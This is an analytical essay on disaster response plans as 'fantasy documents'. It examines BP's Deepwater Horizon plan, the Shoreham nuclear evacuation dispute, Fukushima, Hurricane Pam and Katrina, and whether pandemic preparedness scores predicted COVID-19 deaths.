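Congress introduced stricter rules on worst-case planning after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, so the next great American spill tested plans that companies had written under those rules. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left a BP well leaking under about 5,000 feet of water. The leak took 84 days to bring under control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the well released about 4.9 million barrels, plus or minus 10%, or roughly nineteen times as much as the Exxon Valdez.

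The Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, had approved BP's regional response plan, dated 30 June 2009. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and seals among the sensitive wildlife of the Gulf, where none of them live. According to HeraldNet's *BP’s spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*, the Associated Press found that BP had also named as a wildlife expert a professor who died in 2005, and had given wrong telephone numbers for several other experts. A link in the plan led to a Japanese home-shopping site, according to Mother Jones (2010).

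These mistakes matter mainly as evidence of how people used the plan. None of them stopped anybody from capping the well, and a careful editor could have corrected them all in a week. A responder who had tried to phone the experts would have discovered the errors, and so would a regulator who had checked the text closely. The watchdog group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) suggested in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that no regulator had seriously read it.

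The group also complained that the plan had no information about how to cope with a deepwater blowout, an uncontrolled flow from a well. BP did have a sentence on the subject, which said that if nobody could shut off the source, the company would "assemble a team of technical experts to respond to the situation." This meant planning the response after the disaster had begun.

BP's planners had described a larger blowout than the one that happened. Their appendix on worst cases included an exploratory well releasing up to 250,000 barrels a day, as Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010) pointed out. Federal scientists eventually estimated the real flow at about 62,000 barrels a day. The same appendix contained a much smaller worst case, which Environmental Defense Fund (2010) reported as a total of 177,400 barrels for sites more than ten miles offshore. The real well would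 have passed that total in about three days.

In 2010, Clarke wondered how the industry's experts could have failed to imagine a large release in the Gulf. He noted that a 1979 blowout there, in which the blowout preventer (the device meant to seal a well in an emergency) also failed, had lasted nearly ten months. But BP's appendix shows that the company had considered a flow four times the real one and claimed that it could cope. Possibilistic thinking did little good here because nobody then examined closely whether the company had the means to respond.

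### The capacity that BP claimed

BP told regulators in a March 2010 report that it could skim and remove 491,721 barrels of oil a day, according to PBS, citing the Washington Post. That rate was almost twice the flow in the company's worst-case scenario and would have cleared the entire spill in ten days. When about 2 million barrels had entered the Gulf and the well was still leaking, skimming had averaged less than 900 barrels a day.

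Companies based their large claims about oil recovery on a standard measure called effective daily recovery capacity, which officials created after the Exxon Valdez spill. Caplis's *How Much is Enough?* explains that US agencies used it to estimate how much oil a company's skimmers could recover in a day, then compared the total with the worst-case spill in the company's plan. The measure assumes that skimmers work in daylight under ideal conditions. A company could therefore match any worst case on paper by listing enough skimmers.

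At sea, oil spreads out and skimmers collect mostly water. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group estimated that a typical free-floating slick is around a tenth of a millimetre thick. Past studies found that, in waves, only about a third of what skimmers picked up was oil, and some of that was emulsified with water. Crews can burn a slick only where it is at least two or three millimetres thick, so boats had to gather the oil first. A fire-resistant boom, 500 feet long and towed in a U shape, held 500 to 1,000 barrels.

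A regulator who compared 491,721 with 250,000 would have concluded that the response could remove all the oil and that little danger remained. The measure described the equipment but looked like a prediction of results, so it could mislead regulators without anyone lying.

### Five plans with the same walruses

On 15 June 2010, with the well still leaking, a House subcommittee questioned the heads of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. Its staff had collected all five companies' response plans for the Gulf. Edward Markey, who chaired the hearing, called them "90 percent identical" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, preliminary transcript, 2010). Like BP, three of the other companies had planned to protect walruses, and two had listed the same dead expert.

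The five oil companies' spill plans were alike in more than their treatment of wildlife. In *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman*, Waxman (2010), who chaired the full committee, said that one contractor, the Response Group, had written all five plans and had itself called them cookie-cutter. He quoted BP's and ExxonMobil's sentences about stopping a blowout, which were identical except for the company's name. Chevron and Shell claimed that they could handle more than 200,000 barrels a day, and ExxonMobil more than 150,000. All five companies relied on the same equipment contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant at Kiln, Mississippi. Responders used about 1.8 million gallons of dispersant during the Deepwater Horizon spill.

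Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, replied that the similarity between the companies' plans should not come as much of a surprise, according to Oil Watchdog (2010), a campaign group's blog. He had a point, since neighbouring towns reasonably share fire engines, but shared equipment can only be in one place at a time. Representative Mike Doyle told the hearing that federal scientists had already warned that the government could not handle another spill at the same time. Efficiency is also a poor excuse for plans that mention walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

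Bart Stupak, who led the committee's investigations, found that ExxonMobil's plan devoted 40 pages to dealing with the press, compared with nine on removing oil and five on protecting wildlife and other resources. The company had drafted 13 press releases in advance. It had also prepared an answer to questions about criminal charges, saying that there were no grounds for them and that the event was clearly an accident. This is the clearest evidence in either case that a company wrote part of a response plan for an audience. A company with a real emergency plan also has to talk to reporters, but the other four companies had only short sections on the media.

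The legislators had political reasons to be harsh, and Markey exaggerated when he accused the industry of doing "zero disaster planning". The most useful remarks may have come from Joe Barton, a Texas Republican who defended the companies. He insisted that they had the expertise and incentive to write good plans, but agreed that these plans were inadequate. He said the companies' plan for a blowout had amounted to "cross your fingers and hope a blowout preventer works". He thought everybody had trusted the device because there had been no major accident on the outer continental shelf in 50 years. Trusting it for that reason is an example of the disqualification heuristic. The record also included a platform explosion off California in 1969, as Doris Matsui reminded the same hearing.

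Regulators shared the blame, as they had in Alaska. Bob Graham, co-chair of the national commission on the spill, said that the government had "let it happen" and that its regulators were "consistently outmatched" (KUNC, 2011).

### How much oil they recovered

The Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Federal Interagency Group Issues Peer-Reviewed 'Oil Budget' Technical Documentation* (2010) gives the federal government's final estimate of where the oil went. Responders captured 17% at the well, burned 5%, skimmed 3% and dispersed 16% with chemicals. Another 13% dispersed naturally, and 23% evaporated or dissolved. The remaining 23% was unaccounted for, though some of it had reached the coast or formed tar balls.

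These numbers are rough. Only the oil captured at the well was measured directly. Nobody had measured how much oil was in the liquid that skimmers collected, so the scientists assumed 20%, with a range from 10% to 40%. The skimmers may have recovered between about 80,000 and 320,000 barrels; the official estimate was 160,000. The scientists designed the estimate to guide the response and warned against using it to judge environmental damage. But even the highest figure for skimming is under 7% of the spill.

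Clarke had set the bar for a successful response at 20% and predicted that BP would miss it. His prediction held for getting oil out of the water, which is what he was writing about. Of the roughly 4.1 million barrels that entered the water, skimmers recovered about 4% and burning removed another 6%. Dispersants treated more, but they only move oil from the surface into the water below. Captured and skimmed oil together come to 980,000 barrels, exactly 20% of the total, but most of that oil never entered the water.

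Some people in the industry would not have been surprised by this result. Clarke told Grist in 2010 that he had once called such plans fantasy documents at a conference full of regulators and oil people. Afterwards, a man came up to him and quietly conceded the point, but added that "we kind of have to pretend" to have an answer to such spills. This is one anecdote about an unnamed man, but it suggests that some of the people behind a fantasy document may not believe in it.

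### Stopping the well

BP did much better at containing the oil, which it had barely planned for. Commission staff found that, apart from slowly drilling a relief well, the company had "no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout", as quoted in Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010). The regulator had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing the work, and one of them compared it to standing in a hurricane. Yet within weeks BP had designed, built and used new containment equipment. The staff called this impressive, but said it was necessary only because nobody had anticipated a blowout on the seabed, according to the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission releases two new draft staff working papers* (2010).

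The National Incident Commander, who led the federal response, said in his report that the Deepwater Horizon spill was more like Apollo 13, the Moon mission whose crew survived an explosion by improvising, than the Exxon Valdez. No diver could reach a wellhead at that depth. The comparison is fair to the engineers, but it also means that BP had no relevant experience when it assured regulators that it could cope.

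The industry had experience of ordinary spills. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, the response system that Congress set up in 1990 had dealt effectively with about 1,500 incidents a year, but planning for an uncontrolled release from an offshore well was deficient. Much of BP's plan could have been operational for a ruptured fuel tank in a harbour, but it was a fantasy document for a deep-water blowout, where the company promised far more than anybody had ever achieved.

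The commission's staff wanted oil companies to write detailed plans for stopping deepwater blowouts and the government to review them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, government praised for inventive response to oil spill* (2010). Engineers had capped a well under 5,000 feet of water by July 2010, and later plans could draw on that experience. But companies still had no example of a response that skimmed most of a large spill off the open sea.

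## Nuclear evacuation plans and borrowed experience

Alaska's oil companies borrowed their assumptions from smaller oil spills. Electricity companies planning for a serious reactor accident have even less experience to draw on, so they have relied on the apparent similarity between such accidents and storms or floods. The evacuation plan for the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, which Clarke studied with Perrow, is a good test of how far such borrowing can go, because its supporters and opponents fought over it for six years and left a long public record.

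### How planners borrow experience

Planners who have never managed a particular kind of disaster borrow methods from a kind they know, and expect them to succeed again. A utility whose crews have always restored power after storms may expect that the same crews, radios and command centre could evacuate people from around a damaged reactor.

The comparison is usually partly true. Whatever the emergency, cars queue at the same junctions and people without cars need buses. Besides storms and floods, Guillén lists wildfires, tornadoes and train wrecks among the frequent disasters that managers have likened to rare ones. Planners go wrong when the two events differ in a way that determines whether the method works, and nobody has checked for that difference.

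### LILCO's plan

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham nuclear plant on the north shore of Suffolk County. Federal rules required a plan to protect people within about ten miles, and state and local governments normally help write and carry out such plans. Suffolk County had supported the plant for years but began to reconsider in early 1982, according to *Decision* (1985), a ruling by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board. In February 1983 the county resolved that no local plan could protect its residents and refused to adopt one. LILCO (1983) quoted the resolution in a brief to the commission. The county thought a plan would mislead residents into believing they were protected, which is close to the objection Clarke made to fantasy documents sixteen years later.

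LILCO wrote its own plan and submitted it that May. No applicant for a reactor licence had ever taken on all the planning outside its site. The company created a Local Emergency Response Organization, staffed mainly by its employees and contractors, with help from the Red Cross, the Coast Guard, and bus and ambulance companies. Opponents of the plan raised 97 objections, and 86 witnesses testified over nine months.

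In October 1984, LILCO's lawyers drafted a decision for the licensing judges to adopt, which said that experience from floods and hurricanes was relevant to radiation emergencies, as other licensing boards had found (LILCO, 1984). The county replied that people fear radiation more than other dangers and that a reactor accident can develop very fast. The sociologist Dennis Mileti, a witness for LILCO, answered that every hazard is unique in some respects. LILCO also pointed out that its workers were "familiar with the demands of emergency restoration of electric power."

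This is a plain example of an apparent affinity. The workers normally repaired power lines, but the plan needed some of them to direct traffic, which is usually a job for the police. LILCO's record with storms was also flawed. After Hurricane Gloria hit Long Island in September 1985, some customers waited more than a week for their power to return.

### Would emergency workers stay?

The county argued that many workers would look after their own families before reporting for duty, or would not report at all. Sociologists call this role conflict. Erikson, a sociologist known for his book on the Buffalo Creek flood, testified about it for the county. Guillén, summarizing Clarke, warns against assuming that relief workers will stay at their posts.

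LILCO had strong evidence that emergency workers would stay. The Disaster Research Center had interviewed more than 6,000 of them and had not found one who abandoned an emergency role. If those cases were independent, the desertion rate was at most about one in 2,000 at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic used for years without a disaster. This estimate applies to Shoreham only if the workers there resembled those interviewed and faced a similar danger. The researchers may also have been more likely to interview workers who stayed than workers who left. LILCO conceded that individuals sometimes leave, but argued that organizations can cope without a few of them.

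School bus drivers were a harder case because they had little emergency training. In 1986 the appeal board told the licensing board to reconsider them, and both sides cited evidence from other plants. LILCO (1988) cited a bus company near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where 108 of 110 drivers reported for duty during the 1979 accident. A rescue officer near the Zimmer plant in Ohio had testified that about 95% of his squad and 25% of local firefighters would not respond to an accident there.

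The Pennsylvania figure is better evidence because it records what people did. The Ohio figure came from the officer's conversations with colleagues, and his squad had only 16 members. But the Pennsylvania sample was also small, with 110 drivers from a single company, and a school superintendent in the area said that some drivers had left early. The licensing board decided the question in LILCO's favour in 1988. On this point the borrowed experience was reasonably good, at least for workers who had trained for a specific job.

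### The exercise of February 1986

Suffolk County tried to stop LILCO from rehearsing its plan by making it a crime to simulate the roles of county officials in a test. A federal court struck down the law on 10 February 1986 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk*, 1986), and LILCO held its exercise three days later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluated the exercise.

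In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Decision* (1988), the judges found fundamental flaws, meaning failures serious enough to block a full licence until LILCO corrected them. LILCO had been slow to send out traffic guides and had not trained its staff well enough, but most of the flaws concerned communication. Messages broke down inside the response organization, the public received confusing and conflicting information, and reporters received incorrect information. FEMA had declined to give an overall judgement because the state and county had not taken part, but its witnesses said that any judgement would have been negative.

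In one test, FEMA told staff in each of three areas that a siren had failed, so drivers had to tour the streets with loudspeakers. They took 70 minutes in one area and 78 in another. In the third, they had covered only about half the streets after 90 minutes. Under American planning guidance, utilities were to allow for a radiation release as little as half an hour after an accident started. FEMA thought the drivers were too slow but did not treat the delay as a threat to public safety.

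LILCO argued that a flaw was fundamental only if more training or equipment could not readily fix it. The judges rejected this definition because the public would be unprotected either way until the flaw was fixed. LILCO's distinction still helps in deciding whether a plan is a fantasy document. Practice can fix slow dispatch and garbled messages, and LILCO held another exercise in June 1988 that satisfied FEMA. Clarke and Perrow called the organizational failure at Shoreham prosaic. Perrow was not a complete outsider, since *Charles Perrow CV* lists consulting and testimony in 1986 to help the Suffolk County Legislature oppose the plant.

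### Assuming the county would help

LILCO also lacked the legal power to do much of what it had planned. In February 1985 a New York court ruled that only government bodies could perform certain emergency functions. The disputed functions included directing traffic, towing cars off public roads and activating sirens. The appeal board upheld the result that October and noted that managing traffic had nothing to do with radiological safety, which federal law reserves to the national government.

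LILCO replied that state and county officials would respond in a real accident whatever they said beforehand. The governor had given this some support in December 1983, when he said that both governments would help as far as they could. By 1985 the county's chief executive agreed, though the county remained officially opposed. In July 1986 the Commission overruled its own boards. According to a court opinion published in the Environmental Law Reporter, it told the licensing board to assume that the county would act responsibly and use LILCO's plan as its best source of information and options.

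The assumption is plausible about willingness, since few county officials would have stood by during a meltdown to make a point. But they had refused to study the plan or train with it, so they would not have known which roads to close or whose orders to follow. The county and state themselves argued that they would respond but could not do so competently. LILCO called this a "bizarre notion," and it does sound like a threat, but the airport rules require everyone with a part in an emergency plan to review it each year for much the same reason. The Commission had in effect counted the local governments as responders because they ought to be responders.

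No court or board settled how the officials would have behaved. In 1987 a licensing board refused to decide the matter in LILCO's favor without a hearing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Concluding Initial Decision on Emergency Planning* (1988) then ended the dispute by penalizing the state and local governments for not complying with orders to disclose evidence. It also describes LILCO's search for a radio station to broadcast its warnings. A local station withdrew, a Connecticut station's participation became doubtful, and the tenth revision of the plan relied on the state's emergency network through a station in New York City. The governments objected that this station had not agreed to take part.

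The Commission authorized full-power operation in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that the state could dismantle it. Shoreham had cost more than five billion dollars and had run only in low-power tests, and nobody ever had to use its evacuation plan.

### Three Mile Island

On 30 March 1979, two days after the Three Mile Island accident began, Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and pre-school children within five miles of the plant to leave. The advice covered only a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, roughly two in five residents within fifteen miles. The county's witnesses in the Shoreham hearings put the number who left without being advised to at 141,500.

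Planners call this a shadow evacuation, in which people leave without official advice to do so and may block the roads for those in more danger. These people are not panicking, and witnesses on both sides at Shoreham agreed that they act reasonably given what they believe about the danger. At Three Mile Island, most of those who left did so over several days, without serious disorder.

They disagreed about why so many had gone. The county thought that people had left because they already feared radiation, and that Long Islanders would do the same. Its polls suggested that up to half of the population would try to leave. Mileti blamed official communication and called Three Mile Island an "information disaster." Officials had discussed zones of five, ten and twenty miles, and had given conflicting accounts of a hydrogen bubble in the reactor. In the county witnesses' own survey, 70% of evacuees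 cited conflicting information as a reason for leaving. Mileti expected a shadow evacuation of no more than 20% to 25% at Shoreham if LILCO gave clear instructions. LILCO also cited a 1982 accident at the Ginna plant in New York State, where officials communicated well and people did not overreact.

Mileti's explanation is credible, and the county's polls were weak evidence. LILCO commissioned its own polls to show how much the answers depended on the wording of the questions. But his reassurance depended on LILCO communicating well, and communication is what went wrong in the 1986 exercise. Ginna was a much smaller emergency, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a meltdown. Even Mileti's estimate allows for heavy traffic. If a quarter of Suffolk County's population of about 1.3 million had left, more than 300,000 people would have been travelling, and the bridges and tunnels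 off Long Island are all at its western end.

### Fukushima

Japan had dealt with a nuclear emergency before 2011. In 1999 an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura led officials to evacuate about 160 people and to tell some 310,000 others to stay indoors for about a day. Parliament then required off-site emergency centres near nuclear plants, where national and local officials would direct the response together.

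The centre for the Fukushima Daiichi plant stood about five kilometres from the reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the plant's power, and three reactors melted down over the following days. The earthquake also damaged the roads officials needed to reach the centre and knocked out much of its power and communications. The building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and staff abandoned it on 15 March for Fukushima City, about 60 kilometres away. Planners had drawn on an earlier accident that left the surrounding town intact, and they had not allowed for one that coincided with an earthquake.

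During the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan's government widened the evacuation zone from three kilometres to ten and then to twenty in less than a day. An independent commission set up by the country's parliament reported in 2012 that only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when officials ordered the first evacuation. Some people moved several times, and some went to places with more radiation than the places they had left. About 150,000 people eventually left their homes, many of them for years.

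Evacuation was most dangerous for patients. The commission found that at least 60 people from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant had died by the end of March from causes linked to the evacuation. Some had spent hours on buses without medical care. Fukushima Prefecture has since certified more than 2,300 deaths as disaster-related, a category that includes deaths from exhaustion, interrupted treatment and the strain of displacement. The earthquake and tsunami directly killed fewer people there, roughly 1,600. Some of the certified deaths would have happened without the nuclear accident, because the tsunami also destroyed homes and hospitals. A United Nations scientific committee has found no health effects among residents that it can attribute directly to radiation, though doses would have been higher if nobody had left.

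Fukushima gives mixed evidence on role conflict. Many local officials and medical staff kept working, but the mayor of Minamisoma, a city partly inside the evacuation zone, appealed on YouTube for help because lorry drivers would not bring in supplies. The drivers had no emergency role or training, so their refusal supports the prediction by LILCO's witnesses that people without a clear role would be the ones to stay away. It also suggests how much a response depends on people whom planners have not trained.

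### When borrowed experience is sound

Large evacuations often succeed. In November 1979 a train carrying propane and chlorine derailed in Mississauga, near Toronto. Police and other officials moved more than 200,000 people, including the patients of several hospitals, and nobody died. In 2005 Sandia National Laboratories, working for the American nuclear regulator, counted 230 evacuations of at least 1,000 people in the United States between 1990 and mid-2003. It examined fifty of them closely and concluded that evacuation generally saves lives. In about a third of the fifty, people outside the official zone also left, usually without causing serious problems.

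Panic is rare too. According to the witnesses LILCO cited, people panic only when they believe they may die, see a way out and think it is closing. This can happen in a burning theatre but seldom in open country. A planner who expects residents to behave sensibly is therefore drawing on a large body of evidence. But storm evacuations sometimes go badly. When more than two million people left the Houston area before Hurricane Rita in 2005, about a hundred died in connection with the evacuation, including 23 nursing home residents whose bus caught fire.

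The relevance of a borrowed case depends on its scale and speed, contamination, and how responders behave. Scale was not the main obstacle at Shoreham, since the evacuation of Mississauga shows that a well-organized police force can empty an area as populous as the zone around the plant. The comparison weakens if many people elsewhere on Long Island also leave.

Speed was a bigger problem. Forecasters usually see a hurricane coming days ahead, so people can leave before it arrives. Some reactor accidents would allow almost as much time (the governor's advice at Three Mile Island came on the third day), but others could release radiation within hours. Mississauga is a better guide than any hurricane on this point, because its officials had no warning.

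People fleeing a flood are safe once they reach high ground, but people leaving a reactor accident may carry radioactive material with them. LILCO therefore needed reception centres where staff could check evacuees, and in 1986 Nassau County barred it from using the Coliseum there as one. Mississauga's residents were home within a week, but contamination from a reactor accident can keep people away for years, and a plan based on storm evacuations may offer little guidance for that.

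LILCO could reasonably expect its own trained workers to turn up, but its plan also relied on workers doing unfamiliar jobs, on radio stations that kept changing, and on governments that refused to practise. These weaknesses were partly political, and a cooperative county would have removed several of them.

LILCO also promised less than Clarke implies. Clarke describes regulators trying to convince people that everyone can be evacuated from congested Long Island. LILCO told the judges that the rules did not require it to protect everyone, and it cited another licensing board's view that no plan could work very well in the worst fast-moving accidents. These admissions count in its favour, though few residents would have read the legal filing that contained them. Its plan might well have worked for a slow accident if the county had joined in. But nobody had relevant experience of evacuating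 Long Island in a fast accident with a large release, and the word "fantasy" is fair wherever the company claimed more than its admissions to the judges allowed.

### Civil defence for nuclear war

Clarke found the same reasoning in American planning for nuclear war. Officials treated an attack as a larger version of the disasters that local civil defence offices already handled, such as floods and tornadoes. Guillén reports that Clarke concluded this similarity between localized natural disasters and nuclear war is "essentially a fantasy."

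In the early 1980s FEMA was planning for "crisis relocation", in which about 150 million people would leave likely targets for the countryside during the days of tension before an attack. One of the largest American evacuations until then had moved about half a million people away from Hurricane Carla in 1961, so the planners were relying on experience from an evacuation about 1/300 the size. The plan also depended on several days of warning, although missiles could arrive within half an hour of launch.

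The planners had a closer precedent in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where relief workers came from undamaged towns nearby. Hurricane relief also relies on crews from places the storm missed. But after attacks on hundreds of American cities, the rural areas expected to send help would already be sheltering evacuees, and many would face fallout themselves. A number of cities and counties refused to take part in crisis relocation, much as Suffolk County refused to take part in evacuation planning for the Shoreham nuclear plant, and FEMA had dropped the programme by the mid-1980s.

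## Whether plans that cannot work do harm or good

FEMA dropped crisis relocation before anyone had to carry it out, so no one died because of its weaknesses. Guillén found *Mission Improbable* unclear on whether such a plan does damage before a disaster. In some places, he wrote, Clarke seems to argue that organizations write fantasy documents and carry on as before. Towards the end of the book, Clarke argues instead that these organizations become less vigilant, miss chances to learn, and may neglect prevention because staff believe an effective plan is in place. Guillén suspected that the plans do make danger worse, but wanted better support for the claim.

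Both claims could be true, but of different people. A response plan will not change how engineers work if they never read it, but a regulator who reads it may approve something she would otherwise have refused. A plan that cannot work might also do some good.

### Approval for a hazardous activity

The easiest harm to trace is that a plan helps a dangerous activity go ahead. LILCO and BP each needed an emergency plan to get full permission to operate, and regulators gave both companies that permission even though BP's claims about recovering oil were unrealistic.

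It is harder to say what regulators would have done with an honest plan. Alaska depended on oil revenue and might well have accepted a plan that admitted nobody could clean up a large spill. But the admission could have led people to ask for better prevention. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill had discredited the cleanup plans, Congress required new tankers to have double hulls and loaded tankers in Prince William Sound to have escort vessels. This suggests that doubts about cleanup can lead to better prevention, though a disaster that size would have produced new rules whatever was in the plans.

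A planning requirement can also work against the applicant. At Shoreham, the fight over evacuation helped keep the plant from ever operating commercially. Residents elsewhere may not have a county government willing to fight for as long as Shoreham's did.

### Complacency in Alaska

Alyeska once employed a group whose only job was to prepare for and respond to spills. According to Clarke, the company "seriously diluted" this team in the early 1980s because of overconfidence, and by 1989 its members had other main responsibilities.

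Cost-cutting would explain the change equally well. A full-time team that has gone years without a major spill is an obvious place to save money. The Coast Guard's cuts to ship tracking near Valdez could likewise reflect complacency or a tight budget.

Even if Alyeska was complacent, its response plan may not have been the reason. The confidence Clarke described came from years without a catastrophe. Managers who expected to recover 65% of a large spill would have needed people to do it, but Alyeska's managers shrank the team as if nobody would ever use the plan. The edition Clarke studied also dates from 1987, after the cuts, although planning had begun in the 1970s. The episode is therefore better evidence that plans can have little connection with daily work than that they make people careless.

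### What planning can leave behind

In 1957 President Eisenhower told a conference of executives who had agreed to help run the government in wartime that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything." He explained that emergencies never happen the way people expect, so they have to throw out their plans and start again, but they cannot start intelligently if they have not been planning.

New York City's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 provides some support for this. The city lost its emergency operations centre when the World Trade Center building that housed it collapsed. Staff set up a replacement within days on a Hudson River pier, where some of the equipment was already in place for a bioterrorism drill planned for 12 September. No plan covered how to rebuild the centre, but they knew what it needed and whom to call.

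Eleven years later, when Hurricane Sandy hit the city, Mayor Michael Bloomberg sidelined the same emergency agency and moved its functions into his own office. Researchers who interviewed officials and first responders described this in the journal Social Text. The federal government had also paid millions of dollars for a plan covering New York and neighbouring states, but a senior city emergency manager said "not once did we open the book". An employee of the sidelined agency said morale had suffered badly after years of work on the city's own hurricane plan.

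The article in Social Text calls these plans fantasy documents, Clarke's term, but it is weak evidence that they were. Officials ignored the plans partly because of politics and personal clashes, and nobody found out whether they would have worked. The interviews show that a government can waste a great deal of money and effort on planning, but not that the plans made the storm's effects worse, except perhaps by demoralizing staff.

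Volunteers did much of the relief work after Sandy, many of them through Occupy Sandy, a network that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. The network had no disaster plan, and several of its volunteers thought this had helped because they did not have to wait for permission. But one organizer pointed out that the protesters had already set up ways to react quickly, for example when police arrested somebody. They had practised working together, though not for a hurricane. Planning is only one way to get that kind of practice.

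A plan that cannot work might also help critics by giving them a promise to quote. The judges at Shoreham found serious flaws before any accident by comparing LILCO's exercise with its plan. In the oil cases, most of the scrutiny came after the spill, too late to protect anyone. Critics also need access to the evidence, and a specific promise is more useful to them than a vague one.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

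In July 2004, officials from about 50 federal, state, local and volunteer organizations met in Baton Rouge for five days to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, water poured over the levees and flooded New Orleans, and more than a million people left the area. Planners estimated that more than 60,000 people might die. Participants worked out how to rescue, shelter and treat survivors, and concluded that they would need about 1,000 shelters. They planned mainly for the aftermath and left much of the detail for later meetings.

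Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80% of the real city thirteen months later. Michael Chertoff, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said that the combination of disasters had "exceeded the foresight of the planners". In Katrina some of the levees collapsed, whereas the exercise had only had water going over them. But the planners had foreseen a flooded city with tens of thousands of stranded people, which was what mattered for the response.

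The exercise did some good. State officials told congressional investigators that it had helped them, particularly in planning medical care for evacuees. Rescuers took people from flooded houses to dry ground, much as participants had proposed. Many then waited there or at the Superdome for days because there were too few buses to take them out of the city. Officials had known before the storm that many residents had no car. Officials also told Congress that FEMA had postponed a follow-up session because it lacked money for travel.

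The Pam exercise therefore supports a modest version of Eisenhower's remark. It gave some people useful ideas and contacts, but it could not supply buses, and the most senior officials seem to have learned little from it. There is no sign that it made anyone complacent, perhaps because its organizers did not pretend the disaster would be manageable.

### Preparedness scores and deaths from COVID-19

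The COVID-19 pandemic tested the plans of nearly every government at once. Shortly before it, in October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5, and the average was 40.2. The index covers much more than plans, but researchers score it from public information, so a country could probably earn points for a plan that existed mainly on paper.

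Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found that countries with higher scores tended to have more Covid-19 deaths per million up to July 2020, though the correlation was weak (0.31). When they adjusted for other differences between countries, the score did not predict deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths. A study of mostly rich countries, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, also found that the index did not predict how countries responded.

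The timing of a comparison matters too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Countries with better scores had higher death rates early on. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with better scores had lower death rates.

Rich countries tend to have older populations, and they count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number of deaths above what would be normal, and divided them by the number expected for a country's age structure:

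ratio = *E* / Σ(*u*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

Here *E* is the country's excess deaths, *u*ᵢ is the rate at which Americans of age *i* died of COVID-19, and *p*ᵢ is the country's population of that age. A ratio of 2 means a country lost twice as many people as it would have at American death rates. The worldwide average was 1.79. After adjusting for national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

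This result depends heavily on who estimated the deaths. Ledesma and colleagues took their main figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist instead, the relationship disappeared. Many countries with low scores do not register deaths reliably, so all three groups had to estimate deaths there with models. The institute's figures for these countries were generally two to three times the WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other estimates rely too much on official counts, which is plausible. But several of them work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and their claim that the analysis "confirms" the value of preparedness is too strong.

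*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found a similar reversal. Based on reported deaths, countries with higher index scores appeared to do very slightly worse after 300 days. After correcting for missing data and age, a score ten points higher was associated with a death rate about 10% lower, though the margin of error just included no difference.

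The separate scores for plans and exercises are more relevant to fantasy documents. In the main analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, scoring five points higher for having a national emergency plan was associated with a ratio 0.05 lower, with a margin of error from 0.11 lower to 0.01 higher. The result for exercising plans was 0.11 lower, with a wider margin of error that also included zero. The result for government effectiveness was 0.21 lower, and its margin of error did not include zero. The United States had the highest overall score but the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. *Explaining covid-19 performance*, an analysis in the BMJ, lists politics and civil society among the factors the index overlooked.

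If false reassurance from plans had been a major cause of death, countries with better scores should have done worse even after these corrections, but none of the corrected results shows this. The studies also give only weak evidence that having a plan helped, and they cannot distinguish sound plans from empty ones.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic. In 2019, many people there and abroad had believed it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world. The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, was for influenza. Officials thought they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, an attitude they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything", but the apparent affinity between influenza and those diseases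 was a poor one.

The strategy's planners were frank in some ways. They assumed nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through Britain, and they allowed for half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those people dying, or about 837,500 deaths at the 2020 population. They aimed to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. When COVID-19 arrived, ministers virtually abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown, without any guidelines on when to start one.

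Officials had already learned that their plans were weak. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capability were insufficient for such a pandemic. When a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza four months later, nobody mentioned this conclusion. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report only in 2020, after another organization went to court. Hallett judged that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

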